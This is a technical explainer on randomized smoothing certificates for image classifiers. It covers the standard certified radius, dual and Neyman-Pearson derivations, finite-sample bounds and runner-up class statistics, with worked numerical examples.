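# Randomized smoothing certificates that use more than the top-class probability

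## Randomized smoothing and the standard certificate

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's predictions provably stable under small changes to the input. It runs a trained model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the aggregate of the answers. Averaging over noise limits how fast the aggregate can change as the input changes, and this limit determines a distance within which the prediction cannot change.

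Randomized smoothing is a defense against adversarial perturbations. Given an image that a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find a change too small for a person to notice that makes the network return a wrong class. Many training methods have been proposed to resist such changes, but stronger attacks have broken many of them. A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation of a given input below a stated size changes the prediction. Most certified defenses depend on analyzing the network's internals, and none had scaled to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, before smoothing did. Smoothing remains in use because it is black-box, meaning it needs only the model's outputs, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still takes it as the baseline for large models.

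### Voting over noise

The trained model is the base classifier, $f$. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ independently to each coordinate of the input $x$. The distribution of this noise is the smoothing distribution, $P$. The vote-smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ returns most often on the noisy copies, and $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ returns this top class on a noisy copy.

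Networks usually also output a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class, and these scores sum to 1. The score-smoothed classifier averages the scores over the noise, instead of counting votes, and returns the class with the highest mean score. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) search for attacks on the mean scores, which have usable gradients, and then certify the classifier that counts votes.

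A higher noise level $\sigma$ allows larger guarantees but hides more of the image. In the ImageNet experiments in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), accuracy on unperturbed images was 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1.00$. Distances are Euclidean ($\ell_2$) and pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

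### The radius and the flat boundary

Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote-smoothed prediction stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $p_A$ exceeds 1/2. This is the standard certificate, and $R$ is its certified radius. (The theorem also has a version that takes in the probability of the runner-up class.) If $p_A$ is exactly 0.99, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$ and the certified radius is $2.33\sigma$, or about 1.16 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Nothing in the formula refers to the architecture of $f$ or to the number of pixels.

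If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the noisy copies scatter around $x + \delta$, and $g$ keeps its prediction as long as $f$ returns the top class on more than half of them. All we know about $f$ is how often it returns that class around $x$. The proof therefore considers the worst case, which is the classifier that returns the top class least often around $x + \delta$ among all those with the measured $p_A$.

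Think of it as filling a region. The region where $f$ returns the top class must hold probability $p_A$ under the original noise, and the worst case makes its probability under the shifted noise as small as possible. The way to do that is to fill the region with the points $z$ where the ratio of shifted density to original density is lowest, and to stop when the total reaches $p_A$. That this greedy rule is optimal is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of hypothesis testing. For two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$ the ratio is

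$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta^{T}(z-x) - \|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends on $z$ only through its position along the direction of $\delta$. Points with equal ratio therefore lie on flat planes perpendicular to $\delta$, and the worst region is everything on the near side of one such plane.

The remaining calculation is one-dimensional. For the region to have probability $p_A$, the plane must be at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. Moving the center of the noise toward the plane by $\|\delta\|$ reduces the top class's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above 1/2 until the center reaches the plane. The certified radius is therefore the distance from $x$ to the plane.

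Salman and colleagues derive the same bound differently. They show that if $h$ is any function with values between 0 and 1, and $\hat h$ is its average over the noise, then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ cannot change faster than $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Because $h$ can take fractional values, the result also covers mean scores, and the radius formula still holds with the top class's mean score in place of $p_A$. The worst case is again a flat boundary, with a score of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. A network that returns 0.8 on every noisy copy gets the same certificate as this worst case with a mean of 0.8, although the two behave very differently. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, report significantly larger radii on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) when the certificate uses the distribution of the scores.

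### Tight for the measurement, loose for the classifier

Earlier guarantees for Gaussian smoothing gave smaller radii from the same $p_A$. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces them to differential privacy (Lecuyer and colleagues) and to the Rényi divergence (Li and colleagues), and describes both as sound but loose. Cohen and colleagues showed that the radius $R$ is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from $p_A$ alone. For any perturbation longer than $R$, the flat-boundary base classifier from the proof has the measured $p_A$, but the perturbation changes its smoothed prediction.

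It concerns only the information used, so a particular classifier may be more robust than the certificate shows. When $f$ has a single flat boundary, the certificate is exact, and a class-changing perturbation exists just beyond $R$. Cohen and colleagues also construct a case where the certificate misses nearly all of the true robustness. Take a one-dimensional input, set $\sigma = 1$, and let $f$ return class B on a short interval around zero and class A everywhere else. Noise is most likely to land in the interval when it is centered there, so class B's probability is highest at $x = 0$. If the interval runs from $-0.0125$ to $0.0125$, that probability is 1%. Then $p_A = 0.99$ and the certified radius is 2.33, but the smoothed classifier predicts class A on the whole line, so the true radius is infinite. Widening the interval until $p_A$ is barely above 1/2 pushes the certified radius toward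 zero, while the true radius remains infinite.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, give this gap a definition. Fix a perturbation size $\epsilon$. The perfect certificate is the lowest probability that the actual base classifier gives to the top class over all perturbations up to that size:

$$\mathrm{PC}(\epsilon) = \inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim P}\left[f(x+\delta+\varepsilon) = c_A\right],$$

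where $c_A$ is the top class. One could compute it only by knowing $f$ everywhere, so it serves as a ceiling: no sound certificate for the same smoothed classifier can exceed it, whatever it measures. The corresponding radius is the largest $\epsilon$ at which this probability stays above 1/2.

Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet model smoothed at $\sigma = 0.25$, looking for adversarial perturbations somewhat longer than the certified radius $R$. They succeeded on 17% of the examples within $1.5R$ and on 53% within $2R$. The length of a successful perturbation is an upper bound on the true radius, so no certificate could have doubled the standard one on about half of those images. The failed attacks are harder to interpret, because the gradient search may have missed perturbations that exist, and because $R$ was estimated from samples, which makes it a little smaller than the exact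 value. There is room for improvement on many inputs, but the gap is probably nothing like the infinite one in the interval example.

Improving the certificate is also separate from improving the base classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. Salman and colleagues raised it on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 by changing only how they trained the network, while keeping the standard certificate.

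### Certifying from samples

Everything so far treats $p_A$ as known. For a neural network, nobody can compute it exactly, so it is estimated by running the base classifier on noisy copies of the input. We call a certificate exact if it is computed as if such statistics were known without error, and finite-sample if it is computed from confidence bounds on them. Only the finite-sample kind is available in practice.

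The procedure of Cohen and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies (they use 100) and take the most frequent class as the guess for the top class.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger batch (100,000) and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ that lies below the true $p_A$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They set $\alpha = 0.001$.
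4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above 1/2, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

The procedure uses one batch to choose the top class and another to bound its probability. If it used the same votes for both, the choice would favor a class that happened to be overrepresented in that batch, and the bound would no longer hold at the stated confidence. A wrong guess from the small batch usually does little harm, because the large batch then gives a lower bound below 1/2 and the procedure abstains.

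The lower bound comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a 1934 method for proportions. With $k$ votes out of $n$, the bound is the value of $p$ at which getting $k$ or more votes has probability exactly $\alpha$. At any smaller $p$, a count that high would be even less likely. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to image fingerprints, writes the same bound as the $\alpha$-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$. The method assumes yes-or-no outcomes, so mean scores need a different interval. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) offers a strictly better version of Clopper-Pearson and a way to stop sampling as soon as the votes suffice for the desired radius.

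Estimating $p_A$ from samples reduces the certified radius, but the loss is negligible with 100,000 samples. In the earlier example, where $p_A = 0.99$, the exact radius is $2.33\sigma$. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to the top class, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.989 and the finite-sample radius is $2.29\sigma$. With 990 of 1,000 votes, the radius falls to about $1.98\sigma$.

It stops being negligible when the base classifier is nearly unanimous. Suppose every one of the $n$ votes goes to the top class. Then $k = n$, the lower bound solves $p^n = \alpha$, and the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. For 100,000 votes and $\alpha = 0.001$ that gives $\underline{p_A} = 0.999931$ and a radius of $3.81\sigma$. (Cohen and colleagues round this to $4\sigma$; actually reaching $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes.) No input can get more than this from 100,000 votes, even if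 $f$ returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The cap rises very slowly with the number of votes:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | $4.35\sigma$ |

The cap is visible in published results. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it is a radius of 1.91, and Cohen and colleagues report that certified accuracy on ImageNet at that noise level falls from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0.

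The sample budget, which is the number of base-classifier queries available per input, is therefore a constraint. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify a single ImageNet image with 100,000 votes. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that certification typically takes tens of thousands of queries per input, and they consider this a main obstacle to deployment. Zargarbashi and colleagues use only 2,000 queries for their smoothing baseline, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to compute the certificate.

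The guarantee has limits whichever statistic the certificate uses. Sampling error can make it fail with probability up to $\alpha$. It also assumes exact real arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a simple classifier for which ordinary floating-point computation produces wrong certificates, and gives a corrected procedure. Finally, a certified prediction can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a model returning one fixed class with probability 0.75 on every input would be certified everywhere but useless.

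### A worst case over everything that fits

The standard certificate is loose on the interval classifier because $p_A$ is 0.99 both for it and for a classifier with a flat boundary, and the proof has to cover both. Ettedgui and colleagues state the general form: the certificate is the lowest top-class probability, at any allowed perturbation, among all base classifiers that would have produced the same measurements as the real one. This is the standard certificate when $p_A$ is the only measurement, and the perfect certificate when the measurements are so complete that only $f$ fits them.

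Measuring another statistic besides $p_A$ can only remove candidates from this collection, so it never makes an exact certificate worse. Whether the certificate improves depends on whether the statistic rules out the flat boundary that sets the worst case. In the interval example, measuring the vote again at half the noise level would rule it out, because the top class's share would rise from 99% to more than 99.999% for the flat-boundary classifier but fall to 98% for the interval classifier. Computing a radius from several such measurements requires a more general optimization than the greedy filling above.

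Finite-sample certificates do not have this guarantee. Each new statistic needs its own confidence bound, the bounds have to share the failure probability $\alpha$, and a statistic measured under different noise also needs its own queries. Splitting both the 100,000 votes and $\alpha = 0.001$ evenly between two noise distributions lowers the radius cap for unanimous votes from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.61\sigma$. The new statistic is worth measuring only if it increases the certified radius by more than this loss.

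## From measured statistics to a certified radius

The greedy filling behind the standard certificate takes points in order of a single ratio, which is enough to match one measurement. A second measurement gives every point a second ratio, which usually orders the points differently. Giving each measurement a weight and adding the weighted densities produces a single ratio again, but it adds the step of finding good weights.

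### The problem to solve

For a fixed perturbation $\delta$, let $p(z)$ be the density of the noisy copies of the input $x$, and $p_\delta(z)$ the density of the noisy copies of $x+\delta$. Suppose the certifier also queries the base classifier under a second noise distribution $Q$ around $x$, with density $q(z)$, which serves only to gather information. Let $q_A$ be the probability of the top class under $Q$.

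Let $h(z)$ be 1 where the base classifier returns the top class and 0 elsewhere. The certifier knows the average of $h$ under $p$ and under $q$, and needs its average under $p_\delta$. The lowest value compatible with the measurements is the solution of

$$\min_{h}\int h\,p_\delta\,dz \quad\text{subject to}\quad \int h\,p\,dz = p_A,\quad \int h\,q\,dz = q_A,\quad 0\le h(z)\le 1.$$

This is the primal problem. If its minimum is above 1/2, the smoothed prediction at $x+\delta$ is the same as at $x$ for every base classifier that fits the measurements. A certified radius requires this for every $\delta$ shorter than the radius.

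The problem allows $h$ to take fractional values, although a vote is either 0 or 1. The extra candidates can only lower the minimum, so the bound remains valid. Allowing fractional values also makes the bound apply to mean scores. Kumar and colleagues prove the one-measurement version for functions with values between any two numbers $a$ and $b$. A narrower range would tighten the bound, but black-box access gives no grounds for assuming one.

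Allowing fractional values also makes the problem linear, because the objective and both constraints add up $h(z)$ times a known number. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) solve this problem for $p_A$ and $q_A$ and describe it as a linear program with infinitely many variables, one for each point of the input space.

Each additional measurement gives another constraint. Any average of $h$ weighted by a known function fits the same form, whether or not it is a probability. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds the gradient of the smoothed probability, which for Gaussian noise is the average of $h(z)(z-x)/\sigma^2$.

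### Four cells by hand

With four points in place of the input space, the linear program is small enough to solve on paper. A noisy copy falls into one of four cells, with these probabilities:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shifted $P$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| $Q$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| True classifier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The true classifier returns the top class on cells 1, 3 and 4, so $p_A = 0.7$ and $q_A = 0.9$. After the shift, the top class has probability $0.1+0.3+0.4 = 0.8$, so the prediction does not change. The certifier is given the first three rows and the two measurements, but not the last row.

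We first use $p_A$ alone. The ratios of shifted to original probability are 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4, so the greedy rule fills cell 1 and then cell 2, whose original probabilities sum to exactly 0.7. Their shifted probabilities sum to $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$, which is below 1/2, so $p_A$ alone gives no certificate here.

The measured value $q_A = 0.9$ rules out this worst case, because cells 1 and 2 together have probability only 0.2 under $Q$. If the region consists of whole cells, it must leave out exactly one of cells 1 and 2. Leaving out cell 1 would give $p_A = 0.6$, so the missing cell is cell 2, and the true classifier is the only whole-cell candidate left.

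Some fractional candidates also match both measurements. The function with values 2/7, 1, 13/14 and 1 is one example, and it gives about 0.907 after the shift. Proving that 0.8 is the minimum requires showing that no fractional candidate gives a lower value. Solving the dual problem shows this without a search through them.

### Deriving the dual

Give each measurement a multiplier, $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_Q$, and subtract the constraints from the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

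$$L(h) = \int h\,p_\delta\,dz - \lambda_P\Big(\int h\,p\,dz - p_A\Big) - \lambda_Q\Big(\int h\,q\,dz - q_A\Big).$$

If $h$ satisfies the constraints, both brackets are zero and $L(h)$ is simply the shifted probability, whatever the multipliers are. Collecting the terms that contain $h$ gives

$$L(h) = \lambda_P\,p_A + \lambda_Q\,q_A + \int h(z)\,\big[p_\delta(z) - \lambda_P\,p(z) - \lambda_Q\,q(z)\big]\,dz.$$

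Next, drop the two constraints and minimize $L$ over all functions with values in $[0,1]$. Nothing links one point to another any more, so we can choose $h(z)$ separately at each $z$. The best choice is 1 where the square bracket is negative and 0 where it is positive. The minimizer is therefore the indicator of a threshold set,

$$S = \{z : p_\delta(z) < \lambda_P\,p(z) + \lambda_Q\,q(z)\},$$

where the shifted density lies below a weighted sum of the measuring densities. Substituting it back gives the dual function

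$$g(\lambda_P,\lambda_Q) = \lambda_P\,p_A + \lambda_Q\,q_A - \int \big(\lambda_P\,p + \lambda_Q\,q - p_\delta\big)_+\,dz,$$

with $(t)_+$ short for the larger of $t$ and 0. Dropping constraints can only lower a minimum, so $g$ never exceeds the primal minimum, which in turn never exceeds the true shifted probability. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make $g$ as large as possible.

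In the four-cell example, take $\lambda_P = 0.2$ and $\lambda_Q = 1$. The weighted sum is then 0.18, 0.16, 0.44 and 0.42 on the four cells. It exceeds the shifted probability on cells 1, 3 and 4, by 0.08, 0.14 and 0.02, and falls short on cell 2. So $S$ is the true region, and

$$g = 0.2\times 0.7 + 1\times 0.9 - (0.08+0.14+0.02) = 0.80.$$

No candidate can go below 0.80 and the true classifier attains it, which settles the question about fractional candidates.

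The example makes the second measurement look more useful than it usually is. Multipliers 0 and 1 also give 0.80, so $q_A$ alone would have been enough. This is because $Q$ resembles the shifted distribution. A real certifier cannot choose a $Q$ that does so for every perturbation, because the attacker may shift the input in any direction. Ettedgui et al. and Li et al. therefore center the additional noise on $x$ and make it the same in all directions.

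### The generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma

The same threshold set appears in a generalization of the Neyman-Pearson lemma that Ettedgui and colleagues use to build their certificates and credit to a 1952 paper by Herman Chernoff and Henry Scheffé. Let $q_0$ be the shifted density, $q_1,\dots,q_n$ the measuring densities, and $k_1,\dots,k_n$ positive weights, and let $S$ be the set where $q_0 \le \sum_i k_i q_i$. By the lemma, if a function $h$ with values in $[0,1]$ has an average under each of $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that is at least the probability of $S$ under that density, then the same is true under $q_0$.

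The proof takes a few lines. Let $s$ be the indicator of $S$ and consider the product

$$(h - s)\Big(q_0 - \sum_i k_i q_i\Big).$$

Inside $S$ both factors are zero or negative, and outside $S$ both are zero or positive, so the product is never negative. Integrating it shows that $h$ exceeds $s$ under $q_0$ by at least the weighted sum of its excesses under the other densities. Those excesses are non-negative by assumption.

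Li and colleagues use duality because, they write, the Neyman-Pearson lemma cannot handle additional information. This is true of the 1933 lemma, but the 1952 version covers their case when the multipliers are positive. Duality also allows negative multipliers, which can arise because the constraints are equalities.

Either way, the bound is exact when some choice of multipliers makes the threshold set reproduce the measurements. The set is then itself a candidate, so the primal minimum is at most the set's shifted probability, and by the dual bound it is at least that. Points that lie exactly on the threshold can prevent the set from matching the measurements. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) states the one-measurement lemma under the condition that the points sharing any given density ratio have measure zero, which holds for two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$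 and different centers. In the four-cell example with multipliers 0 and 1, cells 1 and 4 lie exactly on the threshold, and the set matches $q_A$ only if it includes both.

An added measurement changes the shape of the worst case. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* the measurements are $p_A$ and the gradient, and the threshold set consists of the points where

$$e^{rz_1} \le a^{T}z + b.$$

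Here $z$ is the noise in units of $\sigma$, $z_1$ is its component along the perturbation, $r$ is the length of the perturbation in the same units, and the constants $a$ and $b$ are multipliers. If $a = 0$, the region is the half-space of the standard certificate. A half-space gives the steepest gradient possible for its $p_A$, so a shallower measured gradient rules it out. When the measured gradient points along the perturbation, the right-hand side is a rising line in $z_1$. An exponential lies below such a line only on an interval, so the worst region is a slab between two parallel planes.

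### The standard certificate from one constraint

With $p_A$ as the only measurement, the dual function is

$$g(\lambda) = \lambda\,p_A - \int (\lambda\,p - p_\delta)_+\,dz.$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, derive the standard certificate from this expression. For Gaussian noise the threshold set is the half-space

$$\delta^{T}(z-x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2 + \sigma^2\ln\lambda,$$

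so the multiplier only sets the position of the flat boundary. The half-space has probability $\Phi\big(\tfrac{\|\delta\|}{2\sigma} + \tfrac{\sigma\ln\lambda}{\|\delta\|}\big)$ under the original noise, and the same expression with a minus sign in front of the first term under the shifted noise. The function $g$ is concave in $\lambda$, and its derivative is $p_A$ minus the first of these probabilities. At the maximum the half-space therefore has probability exactly $p_A$, which gives

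$$\lambda = \exp\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sigma} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The terms multiplied by $\lambda$ then cancel, leaving $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. This is the bound from the Neyman-Pearson proof, and it gives the standard radius.

### Imperfect multipliers

With more measurements, the best multipliers usually have no formula. Ettedgui and colleagues call fitting them a hard stochastic optimization problem, because each step requires integrals over a high-dimensional space. For Gaussian measuring noise, they reduce these integrals to two dimensions, one along the perturbation and one for the distance from that axis. A numerical search generally stops a little short of the optimum.

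This does not endanger the guarantee. The derivation of $g$ never assumed that the multipliers were optimal, so every choice gives a true lower bound. In the four-cell example, where the true value is 0.8, some choices give these bounds:

| $\lambda_P$ | $\lambda_Q$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.20 |

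The first three certify the prediction. The others fail to, but none of them is wrong.

For Gaussian noise and one measurement with $p_A = 0.99$, the best multiplier at the edge of the certified ball is about 15, and the radius is $2.33\sigma$. Fixing $\lambda = 5$ reduces the radius to about $2.13\sigma$, and fixing $\lambda = 1$ reduces it to $1.32\sigma$. When $\lambda = 1$, the integral in $g$ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

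The safety belongs to the whole expression $g$, and not to the threshold set alone. With both multipliers at 1, the threshold set contains all four cells and has shifted probability 1, which is above the true 0.8. The dual function corrects for this by charging the set for exceeding the measurements. Written out,

$$g = \Pr\nolimits_{p_\delta}(S) + \lambda_P\,\big(p_A - \Pr\nolimits_{p}(S)\big) + \lambda_Q\,\big(q_A - \Pr\nolimits_{q}(S)\big),$$

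which here is $1 - 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.6$. Li and colleagues report the shifted probability of the set itself, so they have to control the direction of their numerical errors. They round both multipliers down. Densities are never negative, so smaller multipliers give a smaller set, and its shifted probability cannot exceed that of the exact solution. They also subtract the integration error, which they cap at $1.5\times10^{-8}$, before comparing the result with 1/2.

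The measurements appear in $g$ only through $\lambda_P p_A + \lambda_Q q_A$, so one can account for sampling error by replacing each measurement with its lower confidence bound if its multiplier is positive and its upper bound if the multiplier is negative. Suppose that sampling in the four-cell example establishes only $p_A \ge 0.65$ and $q_A \ge 0.85$. Multipliers of 0.2 and 1 then give a bound of $0.13 + 0.85 - 0.24 = 0.74$. An estimation error changes the bound by the error times the multiplier, so at a multiplier of 15, underestimating $p_A$ by 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.015.

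### The framework of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues set up certification as an optimization over functions so that they could use non-Gaussian noise and measure perturbations by something other than Euclidean length. Their certificate uses one statistic, the top-class probability under the smoothing distribution. Their contribution to certificates with more statistics is the optimization framework, and they suggest additional constraints as future work.

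Their formulation covers a whole set $B$ of allowed perturbations at once. The dual bound is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\,p_A - \max_{\delta\in B}\int(\lambda\,p - p_\delta)_+\,dz\Big\}.$$

The integral, which Zhang and colleagues call the discrepancy, is a hockey-stick divergence (a type of f-divergence) up to scaling. It depends on the noise and the perturbation, and the base classifier affects the bound only through $p_A$. They interpret the $p_A$ term as accuracy and the discrepancy term as robustness. Noise that stays close to the image raises $p_A$, while noise that overlaps well with its shifted copy keeps the discrepancy small.

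For a single fixed perturbation, the paper proves that the dual has no gap when $p_A$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses the fact that averaging two candidate functions gives another candidate, so the achievable pairs of measured and shifted probability form a convex set. A gap can appear when the same multiplier must be used for every perturbation in $B$. The bound is still exact if the same perturbation $\delta^*$ is the worst for every value of $\lambda$, which the paper shows is true in the cases it studies.

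This condition also disposes of the search over directions. They prove that the discrepancy never decreases as any coordinate of $\delta$ grows in size, by pairing each point with its mirror image across a plane through the shifted center. What remains depends on how one measures perturbations:

- For Euclidean length and noise that is the same in all directions, every direction is equivalent, so $\delta^* = (r, 0, \dots, 0)$.
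- For the sum of absolute changes ($\ell_1$), the worst perturbation puts the whole budget on one coordinate.
- For the largest change to any coordinate ($\ell_\infty$), it is a corner of the cube, $(r, r, \dots, r)$.

In $d$ dimensions, the corners of an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ are at Euclidean distance $r\sqrt d$ from its center. With Gaussian noise, certifying an $\ell_\infty$ radius $r$ is therefore as hard as certifying a Euclidean radius $r\sqrt d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the factor $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

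With an additional distribution, symmetry still removes the need to search over perturbation directions, provided that this distribution is also the same in all directions around $x$. With $p_A$ alone, under the noise distributions above, the longest perturbation is the worst, so checking length $r$ covers all shorter ones. Li and colleagues also check only length $r$, within a binary search for the largest certifiable radius. With more informative measurements, however, a shorter perturbation can in principle be worse. For example, if the measurements show that the top class occupies a ball around $x$ and everything far away, but not a thick shell in between, a long perturbation may be safe when a shorter one is not. A sound procedure must then also check the shorter lengths or prove that they are no worse.

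With Laplace noise of scale $b$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations, the dual gives a closed-form radius, $-b\ln[2(1-p_A)]$, which agrees with an earlier result by Teng, Lee and Yuan. Zhang and colleagues have no formula for their new noise distributions, which are more concentrated toward the original image, so they estimate the discrepancy by random sampling. Sampling requires no network queries, and since the discrepancy does not depend on the input, one estimate can be reused for a whole test set. The error scales with the multiplier $\lambda$, and with 100,000 draws and a failure probability of 0.001, their confidence interval extends about $0.006\lambda$ to either side.

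Because the discrepancy is sampled, picking the best multiplier $\lambda$ and estimating its bound from the same samples would bias the bound upward, just as reusing one batch of votes would in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. The practical algorithm of Zhang and colleagues picks $\lambda$ from a grid with a small batch of samples, then computes the bound with a fresh, larger batch.

The reported gains are small for Euclidean perturbations. Using networks that others had already trained, Zhang and colleagues raised certified accuracy over Gaussian smoothing by 1 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 or 2 points on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, it rose from 43% to 46% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 50% on ImageNet. The gains were larger for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at radius 8/255 rose from 25% to 32%, but Zhang and colleagues obtained no useful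 $\ell_\infty$ certificates on ImageNet. All of these gains come from changing the smoothing distribution, which changes the smoothed classifier itself, so they don't show how much a second measurement would add.

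## Probabilities of the other classes

The votes that a certifier draws to estimate $p_A$ also contain a count for every other class. The probability of the runner-up class, $p_B$, is therefore an added statistic that needs no further queries. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues has a version that uses it, in which the prediction stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

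This is the two-class radius. If $p_B = 1-p_A$, the two terms differ only in sign, and the formula reduces to the standard radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The standard certificate in effect merges all the other classes into one, so its radius is also a one-against-the-rest radius.

### What the runner-up adds

The top class can win the vote without a majority, as long as it stays ahead of every other class. The standard certificate requires a majority because it uses no information about how the remaining votes are divided.

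The greedy filling behind the standard certificate shows that the top class still has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ after a shift of length $r$. Filling in the opposite order, starting where the ratio of shifted to original density is highest, gives the runner-up's maximum probability, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. The two bounds are equal at $r = R$.

| $p_A$ | $p_B$ | One-against-the-rest radius | Two-class radius |
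|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | none (abstains) | $0.70\sigma$ |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | $0.25\sigma$ | $0.25\sigma$ |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | $0.25\sigma$ | $0.55\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | $2.33\sigma$ | $2.33\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | $2.33\sigma$ | $2.45\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | $2.33\sigma$ | $2.71\sigma$ |

Using $p_B$ does not increase the certified radius when the runner-up has all the remaining probability. This is always the case with two classes, which is why $p_B$ does not help with the interval classifier. The gain relative to the standard radius is largest when $p_A$ is low and many classes share the remaining probability.

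For a given $p_A$, the number of classes limits how small the runner-up's probability $p_B$ can be. With $p_A = 0.4$, a runner-up at 0.05 requires at least twelve other classes. CIFAR-10 has only nine, so the first row of the table cannot occur there. With nine other classes, $p_B$ is at least 0.067 and the radius is at most $0.62\sigma$.

### Why the rest of the list adds nothing

A certifier could also use the third class, the fourth and so on. For an ordinary prediction, this never increases the exact radius.

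The reason is the arrangement that makes the two-class radius tight. The top class occupies the half-space on the near side of one plane, and the runner-up occupies the half-space beyond a second, parallel plane further along the perturbation. If $p_A + p_B \le 1$, the half-spaces do not overlap, and the slab between them has probability $1 - p_A - p_B$, which equals the total probability of the remaining classes. We can cut the slab into pieces that match their individual probabilities, whatever these are. The resulting base classifier reproduces the full list of class probabilities, and the runner-up overtakes the top class as soon as the perturbation is longer than $R$.

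Suppose the class probabilities at $x$ are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, and the classifier depends only on position along the perturbation, measured from $x$ in units of $\sigma$. It assigns the top class below 0 and the runner-up above 0.84. A cut at 0.39 divides the region between them into two parts with probability 0.15 each, one for each remaining class. Shifting the noise by 0.42 gives the top class and the runner-up the same probability, 0.34, so the radius is $0.42\sigma$, which equals the two-class radius. Replacing the two small classes with thirty classes of probability 0.01 each would change only the cuts between 0 and 0.84, so the radius would stay the same.

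In their tightness proof, Cohen and colleagues assign the whole slab to "other classes". *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) divides it. Its theorem takes an upper bound for every other class, but for ordinary predictions only the largest of these bounds enters the radius. The argument needs only an ordering of the points by density ratio, so it also applies to noise that isn't Gaussian. The formula for the radius is then different, but the bounds for the remaining classes still do not increase the radius.

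### Confidence scores under the same noise

The vote uses only which class has the highest confidence score. The scores contain more detail, such as how often the network is nearly certain and how large the margin over the second class tends to be, but none of it increases the certified radius of a vote-smoothed classifier either.

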